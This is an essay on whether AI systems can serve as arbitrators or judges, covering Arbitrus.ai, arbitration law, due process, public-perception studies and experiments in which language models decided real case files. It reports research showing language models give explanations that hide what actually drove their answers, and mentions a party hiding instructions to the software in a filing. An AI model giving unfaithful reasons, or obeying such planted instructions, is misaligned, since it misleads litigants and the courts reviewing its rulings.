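Fortuna Arbitration, a company led by a Harvard law student, planned to launch Arbitrus.ai on 3 February 2025 at a tenth of the usual cost, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025). *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), written by two of Fortuna's founders and a co-author, describes the system in detail but is inconsistent about the price. It advertises a flat $10,000 in place of $100,000, but a footnote puts the cost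 at about half of the $10,500 in the paper's own example. Either figure is too high for the $2,000 claim.

After one party files a claim, the two sides exchange written arguments and evidence, mostly in seven-day rounds. The hearing consists of written questions and answers, and any cross-examination must take place earlier, in depositions that the parties upload. The system rules within three days of the hearing.

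The software reaches its ruling in two steps. First, several statistical classifiers each predict one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, the respondent wins, the result is mixed, or the case ends in dismissal or some other way. The software weights each prediction by that classifier's accuracy and adopts the most probable outcome. Then a language model finds legal authorities and writes reasons for the outcome already chosen.

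The sample rulings show the danger of working in that order. In one, an insurer wins because the customer did not complete her application, but the legal analysis ends with the suggestion that the insurer's refusal "may not be entirely justified". In another, a mining company wins because its partner broke safety rules, but the analysis establishes only that the company should win *if* the partner broke them. Better models than the 2025 ones would write more consistent reasons, but that might hide the problem, because a fluent justification for a result chosen in advance would look like real reasoning.

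Gandall and colleagues tested the system on 100 disputes that AI had written from real cases. They found two sources that did not support the text, but no invented sources or incomplete answers. They did not test whether the rulings were right, because no human arbitrator decided the same disputes. The founders told Law360, in *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, that the system would decide more cases accurately than human arbitrators.

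Arbitrus.ai also uses human reviewers, although its founders present it as fully automated. A person confirms any ruling that ends a case early and reviews the final sum, partly because the founders did not trust language models with arithmetic. Fortuna may also assign staff to review other rulings before the parties see them. The parties do not choose these reviewers.

### Who may be an arbitrator

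Some countries' laws expressly rule out a machine as arbitrator. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person with full civil rights to act as arbitrator. If the parties name a company, it may only organise the arbitration, so a clause appointing an AI provider would presumably not let the provider decide the case. However, the article is one of the rules on domestic arbitration, and the code does not list it among those that also apply to international cases. A French court might still refuse to recognise a machine as a tribunal in an international case, but it would need another reason.

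| What the law provides | Examples | Prospects for a decision with no human |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators must be natural persons | France (domestic cases), the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain | Almost certainly not an award |
| Arbitrators have human attributes | England, where an arbitrator's authority ends at death; Indonesia, where arbitrators must be at least 35; the UNCITRAL Model Law, under which "a person" approached to serve must disclose conflicts | Probably not an award |
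| No definition of an arbitrator | United States (federal law), the New York Convention | Disputed |

Legislators chose most of this wording without thinking about AI, so a court could decide that a reference to death or age was not meant to exclude it. But the court would then have to invent rules on conflicts, replacement and removal for software. Walters, in *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, compared the arbitration laws of eleven jurisdictions, including Singapore, India and Japan, and found that none clearly provides for a robot arbitrator.

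Congress has not said whether an arbitrator can be an AI, and American scholars disagree about whether the Federal Arbitration Act covers one. *Stranger Disputes* (Szalai 2025) concludes from the Act's history and policy that it would cover an AI arbitrator and make the award final. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans 2026) replies that courts must give the Act's words their ordinary meaning in 1925, when an arbitrator was a human being. It adds that the grounds for cancelling an award, such as "corruption" and "partiality", make sense only for people, so courts would have no real way to review a machine's decision.

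The point about review is only partly right, because the Act also lets a court cancel an award that a *party* obtained by fraud or undue means, which would cover hiding instructions to the software in a filing. But no ground clearly fits a system that malfunctions or favours one kind of party.

Evans also relies on *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for cancelling an award. Evans reasons that they therefore cannot enlarge the meaning of "arbitrator" either. This argument is weaker than the one from ordinary meaning, because the Court was interpreting a closed list of grounds, whereas another section of the Act requires courts to follow whatever method of appointment the parties chose.

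Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, accepts that an old statute can cover inventions nobody foresaw, but concludes that "arbitration" in 1925 meant a decision by a person. Horton argues that state law therefore governs, so each state could enforce AI decisions or refuse to. Evans would leave the change to legislators and proposes that Congress require specific consent, explanations and new grounds for review, among other things. California's new ban limits what arbitrators may delegate to AI, but does not directly address a contract that appoints no human arbitrator.

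### An award, a contract or neither

The New York Convention matters most when the loser's assets are abroad. Lehmann, in *The New York Convention's Borderline*, argues that an AI arbitrator's decision is not an award under the treaty. Lehmann considers the treaty's references to appointing arbitrators and authenticating awards, which suggest human arbitrators, only superficial clues. The main objection is that adjudication means searching for a just result in the particular case, whereas a language model predicts what arbitrators would probably say. Similarly, if two parties agreed to toss a coin, the result would not be an award even if it were written up as one.

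Evans makes the same comparison with coins and astrologers, but it is weak because an AI system's answer depends on what both sides submit, and a coin toss does not. The legal ability of current models also shows that a system that predicts text can analyse a dispute. Lehmann's objection applies better to Arbitrus.ai, whose classifiers forecast which side will win. A stronger argument is that, in the 1958 New York Convention, states agreed to give up their courts' jurisdiction in favour of people the parties had chosen, and nobody asked them to do so for software. States can enforce more than the treaty requires, so one that wanted to enforce AI awards could do so under its own law.

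A court that does not look closely may enforce an AI decision if a human has signed it. In 2020 two Mexican parties took a lease dispute to Kleros, an online system in which anonymous jurors vote and earn money for siding with the majority. A human arbitrator copied the jurors' decision into an award, and a court in Jalisco enforced it in May 2021. Lehmann calls this an evasion of the treaty, because the arbitrator only certified a result reached elsewhere. The same criticism would apply to anyone who signed an AI decision without forming an opinion, but not to the AAA's AI arbitrator if its human reviewers actually decide.

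The parties could instead treat the machine's decision as a term of their contract. Businesses already do this with expert determination, in which they might ask an accountant to set the price of a company and promise to accept the figure. Courts usually enforce the figure even if the accountant made a mistake, provided the accountant did what the contract required. Evans agrees that a promise to accept an AI decision could bind the parties in the same way.

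Suppose the steel supplier and its buyer had agreed to accept an AI system's ruling on "wilful default", and the system awarded the buyer $6 million. The buyer would sue for the $6 million as a sum due under the contract. The court would ask whether the supplier had agreed to the clause, whether the system had followed the agreed procedure and whether the supplier had an ordinary contract defence, such as fraud. It would not need to decide what "wilful default" means.

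This route is slower because the buyer must first win a lawsuit. If the supplier's money is abroad, the buyer must then get the judgment recognised there without relying on the New York Convention. Parties can avoid both problems by putting money in escrow before any dispute, with instructions to release it to the winner, but few companies would lock up $6 million for this.

### Clauses that nobody negotiates

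The argument from consent assumes that the parties are informed adults who had a choice. Most Americans who agree to arbitrate do so by accepting standard terms for a phone, a bank account or a job. Horton (2025) collected 582 forced-arbitration clauses from the largest American companies. *An Exacerbated Power Imbalance*, a law review article on employment arbitration, cites a 2019 forecast that mandatory arbitration with a ban on class actions would cover more than 80% of non-union private-sector workers by 2024. Companies could add an AI arbitrator to such contracts by changing one sentence.

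Gandall and colleagues concede that "there really isn't" an answer to the objection that big companies do not bargain with consumers. Szalai thinks that an AI arbitration clause signed before any dispute would be enforceable under federal law, but that AI arbitrators are inappropriate for consumer and workplace cases.

Companies have a strong reason to want arbitration by AI alone. Since about 2020, lawyers have answered bans on class actions with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual claims at once so that the company owes a fee on each. Horton reports that under a 2021 AAA fee schedule a company paid $300 for each of the first 500 claims, $225 for each of the next 1,000, $150 for each of the next 1,500 and $75 for each one after that. For 75,000 claims, roughly the number that led Amazon to drop its arbitration clause, those fees would total $6 million. An AI arbitrator could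 decide the same claims very cheaply. Claimants would finally get decisions, but companies would no longer face the fees that push them to settle.

In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce a streamlined procedure for mass claims by ticket buyers. Under the procedure, decisions in a few early cases would bind other claimants who had no notice of those cases and no chance to be heard. The court held the terms unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. As a separate ground, it held that the Federal Arbitration Act did not protect the procedure because it was not arbitration as Congress understood the word in 1925. The decision did not concern AI, but a consumer could use the same reasoning against a clause requiring an AI arbitrator.

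Even between parties with equal bargaining power, consent is weaker when they sign before a dispute, because they don't know what it will be about or which software will decide it. The models behind Arbitrus.ai may change with the cost of running them, so the parties could agree to one system and get another. Under European Union law, a clause signed before a dispute cannot deprive consumers of their right to go to court. In 2022 Congress gave Americans with sexual harassment claims a similar right to refuse arbitration. Extending that rule to AI arbitrators would still let people choose one once they knew what was at stake.

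If parties could agree to an AI arbitrator only after a dispute arose, few would do so, because the side that gains from delay has no reason to accept a fast decision. The AAA's AI arbitrator, which also needs both sides' agreement, was slow to produce awards.

### Who pays the provider

A company that arbitrates thousands of cases matters more to an arbitration provider than any single customer. Gandall and colleagues argue that software is better than a human arbitrator in this respect, because a human may favour a client who brings repeat business, whereas a rigged program leaves evidence in its code. But the software vendor wants repeat business too, and a small adjustment to the program could tilt thousands of decisions without making any one of them look strange. A customer with a $2,000 claim is unlikely to get access to the code.

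Concerns about one side's influence over arbitrators have arisen in American arbitration without AI. The National Arbitration Forum handled 214,000 debt-collection cases in 2006. In 2009 it gave up consumer arbitration in a settlement with Minnesota's attorney general, who had accused it of hiding its financial ties to the collection industry. In *Hooters v. Phillips* (1999), a federal appeals court released an employee from arbitration because the employer's rules made both sides choose arbitrators from a list the employer had drawn up. An employer that picks the only AI system available has even more control over who decides the case than Hooters did.

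One advantage of software is that outsiders can test it. An auditor could run the same case twice with the parties' names swapped, or change the customer's address, and see whether the result changed. Nobody can do that with a human arbitrator, who would remember the first run. The tests would be of little use if the vendor chose the auditor or could keep the results secret.

Gandall and colleagues also plan a feature that would tell a party in advance how the system would rule on a proposed action. They concede that companies would use it more than consumers would. A company's lawyers could try hundreds of versions of a fee or a refusal until they found the harshest one the system would uphold. The founders suggest sending a notice to the other party, but this would not help a customer who has no lawyer to read it.

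### Why consent does not work the same way in court

Broyde and Mei justify an AI arbitrator by the parties' agreement. That cannot justify an AI judge, because a defendant does not agree to be sued. This would remain true even if cheap private decisions drew most disputes away from public courts, as Gandall and colleagues hope. The U.S. Constitution also requires judges to swear an oath and entitles federal judges to a salary, which, as Horton notes, implies human judges. It has no such provisions for arbitrators. American courts have also held that constitutional due process, which governs courts, does not govern private arbitration.

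Agreement between the litigants might still justify a limited experiment. In US federal courts, both sides of a civil case may agree to a trial before a magistrate judge, who lacks the life tenure of other federal judges. The court must tell them that they can refuse without harming their case. A small-claims court could offer an AI decision on similar terms, provided both sides agreed after the dispute arose and either could then have a human judge rehear the case from the start. European data protection law would require similar safeguards for individuals.

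Horton thinks debt collection would suit automation, because the rules are simple and the parties rarely dispute the evidence. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge, though supporters of the idea often cite the country. Horton also describes Xiaozhi, a Chinese system that resolved a Hangzhou lending dispute in 30 minutes in 2019. China's highest court later ruled out replacing judges with AI.

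A voluntary track would miss many of the people it was meant to help. Defendants in debt cases often never respond to the claim, so they would not opt in, and a court that treated their silence as agreement would no longer be requiring consent. The track would mainly serve parties who both turn up and want a quick answer, such as a landlord and a departing tenant who disagree over a deposit.

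## The due-process case for a human decision

A debtor who never agreed to an AI judge can still object that due process requires a human one. Due process is the American term for the procedural protections that the state owes people before it takes their liberty or property. In Europe, the right to a fair trial provides much the same protections. The drafters of both assumed judges would be human, so lawyers now have to base the case for a human judge on protections written for other purposes.

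According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. They usually define it as a right to have a person with final authority review an important automated decision.

Scholars are more divided. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered the possible justifications for such a right against the state and found none sufficient. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed a blind contest called the Henry Test, in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases and a panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each. He argued that if the program does at least as well as the average judge, courts should in principle accept it as a judge. The panel rates opinions by whether they are persuasive,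 except on disputed facts, which need a different test.

### Answering what the decision rests on

A party has the right to answer any material that might decide the case, but cannot do so without seeing it. If a judge privately asks a language model about the dispute, the parties see neither the question nor the reply.

The European Court of Human Rights strictly protects the right of parties to comment on every document in the file. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), a lower court had sent Switzerland's highest court brief comments on an appeal, and nobody had shown them to the person appealing. The European Court found a violation without asking whether the comments had affected the result. An AI memo that a judge reads and then deletes looks much like those comments, because the parties have no chance to respond to it.

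An incomplete prompt can do as much damage as a wrong answer. Suppose the chair in the steel dispute asks a model whether a supplier commits "wilful default" by stopping deliveries to sell at a higher price, and forgets to mention that the buyer had been paying late. A secretary who had read the file might notice the omission, but the model has only the prompt. The supplier's lawyers, who would correct it at once, do not see the prompt.

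The best reply is that this argument is about secrecy, which disclosure would fix. Judges have always drawn on their own legal research and experience, which the parties never fully see. An AI judge that received only the filings, with every input on the record, would respect the right to be heard better than many human judges do. Volokh points out that such a system need not have any channel for private messages. The argument is therefore strong against a human judge who consults AI without telling anyone, but not against an AI judge that works in the open.

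Some would say that a machine cannot hear the parties, however complete its inputs. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication is distinguished by the parties' right to influence the decision with proofs and reasoned arguments. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) infers that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines cannot respond to reasons. One can test whether a system responds to reasons by adding a good argument to one side's brief and checking whether the ruling changes. Today's language models do respond to arguments, though bad arguments sometimes influence them too.

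*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. It also holds that if an AI output supports a judicial decision, the process behind that output must be transparent and open to challenge. A court can easily disclose the inputs, but explaining how the network turned them into a ruling is much harder.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

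Courts give reasons so that the loser can decide whether to appeal, and so that judges have to test their conclusions. Both purposes depend on the stated reasons being the ones that produced the decision. If a judge rules against a tenant out of dislike but gives the lease as the reason, the tenant will appeal on the wrong point.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models explain their answers accurately. They gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written explanations gave other reasons for their answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

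*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers put a hint in each question and looked at the cases in which the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. But the method shows what a court would need to measure before treating a model's reasons as an account of its decision.

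Volokh accepts that the reasons an AI judge gives may not be the real ones, but replies that human reasons often aren't either. People react first and then look for an explanation that will persuade. Volokh cites a 2015 study by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, who found that judges' feelings about litigants often influence their rulings in ways the legal rules do not allow. Psychologists have also shown people a photograph of a face they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and heard them explain why they chose it. In Volokh's view, an AI judge's job is to choose the result with the most persuasive explanation and supply that explanation, "not to write a true account of why the result was reached".

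Huq adds that the state often gives no reasons for its decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections with a single word.

These replies work better for law than for facts. If an opinion interprets a clause correctly, an appeals court can check the argument, and it hardly matters what first suggested it. But when a judge decides which of two witnesses to believe, or chooses a sentence within a range, there are decent reasons for either result. The result then depends on a hidden influence, and a plausible explanation doesn't protect the parties from it.

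One advantage of software is that an auditor could run a name-swapping test on an AI arbitrator, and the result would be better evidence of what caused a decision than any explanation. Volokh suggests giving AI judges such tests periodically, and a litigant who suspects bias would want the right to demand one in their own case.

Combining a machine's reasons with a person's signature can lose the benefits of both. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a tool for unemployment appeals in Nevada that officials expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee who agrees with the recommendation signs the decision. One who disagrees revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. Five minutes is not enough to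 read most transcripts, so the claimant will probably receive reasons that the referee never worked through.

### Who controls the model

A tribunal must be independent, meaning nobody can tell it how to decide, and impartial, meaning it favours neither side. The company that supplies an AI judge chooses its training data, writes its standing instructions and can replace it with a new version. That company may also be a litigant, or have customers who are.

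Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, raised the related worry in Bloomberg Law's *AI can assist human judges but it can't replace them yet* that not all developers try conscientiously to build human values into their systems, and that a model that began in line with those values may drift away from them. A language model's parameters do not usually change by themselves once it is in use, so this drift mostly happens because the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions, possibly without telling the court.

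Volokh proposes designing bias out of AI judges where possible and testing for what remains. This is a good approach to impartiality, where the standard is only that AI judges be at least as fair as human ones. It is less good for independence, which depends on who could change the model after it is tested.

In *Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found that a British court-martial lacked independence partly because the officer who had convened it was closely linked to the prosecution, could dissolve it during the trial, and had to confirm its verdict before it took effect. Findlay, the soldier on trial, did not have to prove that the officer had interfered. A vendor that could swap the AI model halfway through a case would be in a similar position to that officer.

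Courts could remove most of this problem without a human judge. They could keep their own copy of a model, forbid updates while a case is pending, and publish test results before adopting a new version. Control would then pass from the vendor to whoever runs the court's computers. That is often a government department, and governments are parties to many cases. States solved the same problem for human judges by making them hard to remove once appointed. An AI judge would need an equivalent protection, perhaps a fixed term during which nobody may alter it. The argument from independence therefore rules out most commercial chatbots as judges, but a court could in principle build a system that satisfies it.

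### Judgment by someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make an argument that would apply even to an open, honest and independent machine. They start from the idea that in a democracy the people who judge are also people whom others may judge. A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. That knowledge gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Because software cannot go to prison or lose its home, they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

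Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's main example is the criminal jury. They argue for keeping some human judgment even if machines come to perform better by every practical measure. Their 2023 paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, adds that a humane legal system needs mercy, that mercy is possible when the judge and the judged could change places, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle.

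Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the most direct reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that being able to swap roles matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. Restraint in punishment, for example, could come from the voters and legislators who remain subject to the rules the software applies. On this view, human judges must share the defendant's vulnerability, but it does not follow that every judge must be human.

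Volokh and Huq are less sympathetic. Volokh would let the expert panel rate opinions for compassion and says people need compassionate judgments, which need not come from compassionate judges. Huq replies that mercy is given at the official's discretion, so it cannot support a right to anything. A hurried official who looks a claimant up and down may also offend the claimant's dignity more than a machine would.

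Human judges meet the standard only loosely. A federal judge with life tenure is subject to eviction law but is very unlikely to be evicted. Nearly every human judge, including the callous ones, passes if the standard requires only being formally subject to the same law, but many fail if it requires a realistic chance of being in the same position. The argument is strongest for juries, whose members come from the same public as defendants. It is weak for the steel supplier, which is a company. No arbitrator could change places with it, although the fellow traders who judge the quality of a cargo come fairly close.

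### Huq's alternative

Huq mainly worries that a right to a human decision might produce more mistakes. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to call for a human check, but Huq points out that people whom the system had rightly refused would ask for one too, and the reviewer would wrongly approve some of them. Wealthier or better-informed people may be the most likely to ask, and they are not necessarily the ones the system wrongly refused.

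Huq supports this with evidence from settings where officials may depart from a formula. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some researchers found that racial disparities grew as well. Several studies found that probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq would therefore give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" and replace human review of single cases with audits of the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses this and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

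Huq's conclusion applies to fewer cases than the article's title suggests. The article covers predictive software that governments use for large numbers of similar decisions, such as bail and welfare. Huq excludes many matters that now go to trial and would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment. The argument therefore does not cover a dispute over what "wilful default" means in a single contract. Language models have since removed some of the technical limits that Huq relied on in 2020, so a supporter might now extend the argument to contracts. But the evidence about bad overrides comes from predicting crime, where officials can learn the right answer later, so it does not establish that human review makes contract rulings worse.

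Huq also concedes in a footnote that there may be no complete answer to one version of the case for participation. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan links the law's moral claim on citizens to their taking part in its decisions, so error rates will not persuade anyone who agrees with him. Huq does not find Allan's view compelling, but offers no full theory of the state's legitimacy to replace it.

### Article 6

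Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone, in civil disputes and criminal trials, to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time "by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights appears not to have ruled on an AI judge, but its cases fairly clearly support requiring a human one.

The word "tribunal" is the biggest obstacle. The Court has usually defined a tribunal by its function of deciding matters under rules of law after proper proceedings, and software might meet that definition. But in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), a case about irregular judicial appointments, the Court said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see how a program could have moral integrity in the sense the Court meant.

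An AI decision followed by human review is more likely to satisfy Article 6. The Court has long let administrative and professional bodies that fall short of Article 6 decide cases first, provided that a proper court can then reconsider all the relevant questions of fact and law. A benefits agency could therefore probably let software decide claims if claimants could take their cases to a judge with full powers. The judge would have to examine each case afresh, not just quickly check the software's reasons.

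A country would have less freedom to use AI in its ordinary courts. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the government argued that a later appeal had made up for a trial judge's lack of impartiality. The Court held that an ordinary court must itself satisfy Article 6 at first instance. An AI small-claims court would therefore be safer if the law described its output as a proposal that takes effect only when neither side asks for a judge.

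In arbitration, people can give up some fair-trial protections if they do so freely and clearly. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018) that a speed skater had not done so freely, because she had to accept sports arbitration or stop competing professionally. Consumers and employees who must accept a clause requiring an AI arbitrator could make the same argument in Europe.

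### The American balancing test on a $2,500 camera

American courts usually decide how much procedure is due by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file but without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. It upheld the procedure, partly because Eldridge could have a full hearing later.

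Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia devised a dispute that suits the test. A man buys a $2,500 camera online, finds a smudge on the lens and wants his money back, but the seller denies that there is any damage. In their version, the dispute goes to arbitration, where constitutional due process does not apply, so suppose instead that a state small-claims court uses AI to decide it. Does the loser have a right to a new hearing before a human judge?

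As a hypothetical example, suppose that the software decides 100 such cases and gets 10 wrong. Suppose also that a rehearing costs $400, and that a human judge corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but overturns 5% of the right ones. If a judge rehears *n* cases, *w* of which the software got wrong, the number of errors falls by 0.6*w* − 0.05(*n* − *w*).

| Who gets a rehearing | Cases reheard | Wrong decisions among them | Net errors removed | Value at $2,500 each | Cost |
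|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 10 | 1.5 | $3,750 | $40,000 |
| Losers who ask, mostly when the software was wrong about them | 20 | 8 | 4.2 | $10,500 | $8,000 |
| Losers who ask, regardless of whether it was wrong | 20 | 2 | 0.3 | $750 | $8,000 |

A human hearing for everyone fails the test by a wide margin. A hearing on request passes if at least seven of the 20 people who ask were victims of a mistake. Huq is pessimistic about this. A buyer can see whether the lens has a smudge, so a request in this kind of case might be a fairly good sign of a mistake. It would be a weaker sign where neither side knows the right answer, as with a vague contract term. A fee that the court refunds to successful applicants would discourage weak requests, but it would also discourage poor people from asking.

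No court would do the sum so literally, and the buyer has two good objections to doing it. First, the test, at least as the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw read it in 1976, values procedure only for reducing errors, so it gives no weight to the buyer's interest in being heard by a person. Second, the buyer can argue that the test does not apply. Courts use it to decide on additional safeguards, but they treat an impartial decision-maker as part of the minimum that due process requires, however small the claim. If that minimum includes a human judge, no saving could justify removing one. The Supreme Court has never had to decide whether it does.

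### Whether people think AI judges are fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested the public's view in two experiments with Americans. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a short story about the camera, a bail decision or a sentence for manslaughter. The man in the story always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

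| Effect on the fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in place of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that outsiders can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The gap between human and algorithm is clear but modest, roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, judging from the reported margins of error. In the second experiment, a hearing and understandable reasoning together raised ratings about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. An AI judge that offers both would therefore come out about level with a human who offers neither, but behind a human who offers both. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than any feeling that a human would understand the man better, which gives little support to the argument from role-reversibility as an account of what the public wants.

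Other studies have found a similar preference for human judges, with exceptions. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 people about bail and sentencing. Participants generally gave judges who relied on their own expertise higher legitimacy ratings than judges who used AI, but Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that a 2024 study by Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges that was weaker among racial and ethnic minorities. People who expect human judges to treat them badly have less to lose from an AI judge. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes a survey in which 958 Dutch respondents rated automated decisions as more useful than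 those of human experts in important judicial matters.

People's preference for human involvement is easy to satisfy. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found with 264 participants that full automation lowered perceived fairness, and they suggest that hybrid arrangements may preserve trust. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people, comparing a human, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness fully among White and conservative participants and partly among others, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation.

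That result is the best evidence that perceived fairness is a poor guide to fairness. A reviewer who barely looks at the AI's recommendation will rarely change it, so the losing party gets nearly the same decision, for the same reasons, as under full automation. A court could gain public confidence by hiring someone to sign the AI's decisions, even though that person would not have decided anything under the non-delegation rule.

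Litigants also cannot perceive some defects from their own cases alone. In *LLMS on TRIAL*, Hu et al. (2026) tested language models on judicial tasks and found bias, especially when they changed demographic details. More accurate models were, if anything, more biased. A party who read one well-written judgment from such a model would have no reason to suspect bias, which shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

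People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a fair procedure because it is unfamiliar. The participants in all these experiments were judging stories about other people, and most had probably never seen an AI decide anything in court. Their opinions still matter because courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike, and there is some evidence, though researchers dispute it, that people obey more readily when they think the procedure was fair. But a litigant's right to answer the evidence, or to have an independent judge, does not depend on survey results.

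## How AI performs when asked to decide cases

Volokh would accept an AI judge that does at least as well as the average human judge, whatever the public thinks of it. Several research teams have asked language models to decide cases. The most useful experiments reuse case files that researchers had already given to human judges, because the models and the judges then decide the same dispute on the same documents.

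### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used a case adapted from a real appeal at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in which a military chief had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether aiding a crime requires directing the help specifically at that crime.

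Each judge received one of four versions of the file. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent, a real earlier decision of the tribunal, so that it favoured either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Legally, the precedent should affect the decision but the defendant's character should not.

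Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same file to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and ran the model 25 times on each version. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how each change to the file affected the chance of upholding the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same task to 91 law students, whose results the table includes.

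| Who decided | Precedent favours reversal | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | +15 (not significant) | +35 |
| 91 law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | −22 | −6 |

GPT-4o followed precedent, while the judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. They differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did, though the judges had only an hour.

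Posner and Saran think the resemblance to students counts against GPT-4o, since otherwise students would make better judges than professionals. That does not follow, because students may be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's manners and still be worse at most of the job. The experiment is also a weak basis for criticising the judges. It had only 31 people in four groups, and the precedents were only persuasive, so no judge had to follow them.

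The two researchers also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Telling it that real judges take sympathy into account produced no sympathy effect. Telling it to reason as a legal realist, who accepts that judges weigh morality and policy as well as rules, changed its reasons but never the result. The one prompt that had an effect told GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. It then approved the conviction of the sympathetic defendant more often, the opposite of what the judges did.

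Reruns on six other models gave less consistent results. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of them, followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, and it differed from the judges much more than GPT-4o had. Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, and GPT-4.1 in one setting tended to rule against the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that the newer models picked up sympathetic details that GPT-4o's summaries had left out. But they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the difference probably has another cause.

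### An ordinary car accident

Because few judges ever hear a war-crimes appeal, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more routine dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge only has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which would cap that sum at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would not.

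In some versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others, it sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which state was the place of the accident and which was the friends' home, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. Combining these three choices gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.

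Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times. The table shows how often each decision-maker chose the law that Klerman and Spamann considered correct.

| Who decided | Chose the correct law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
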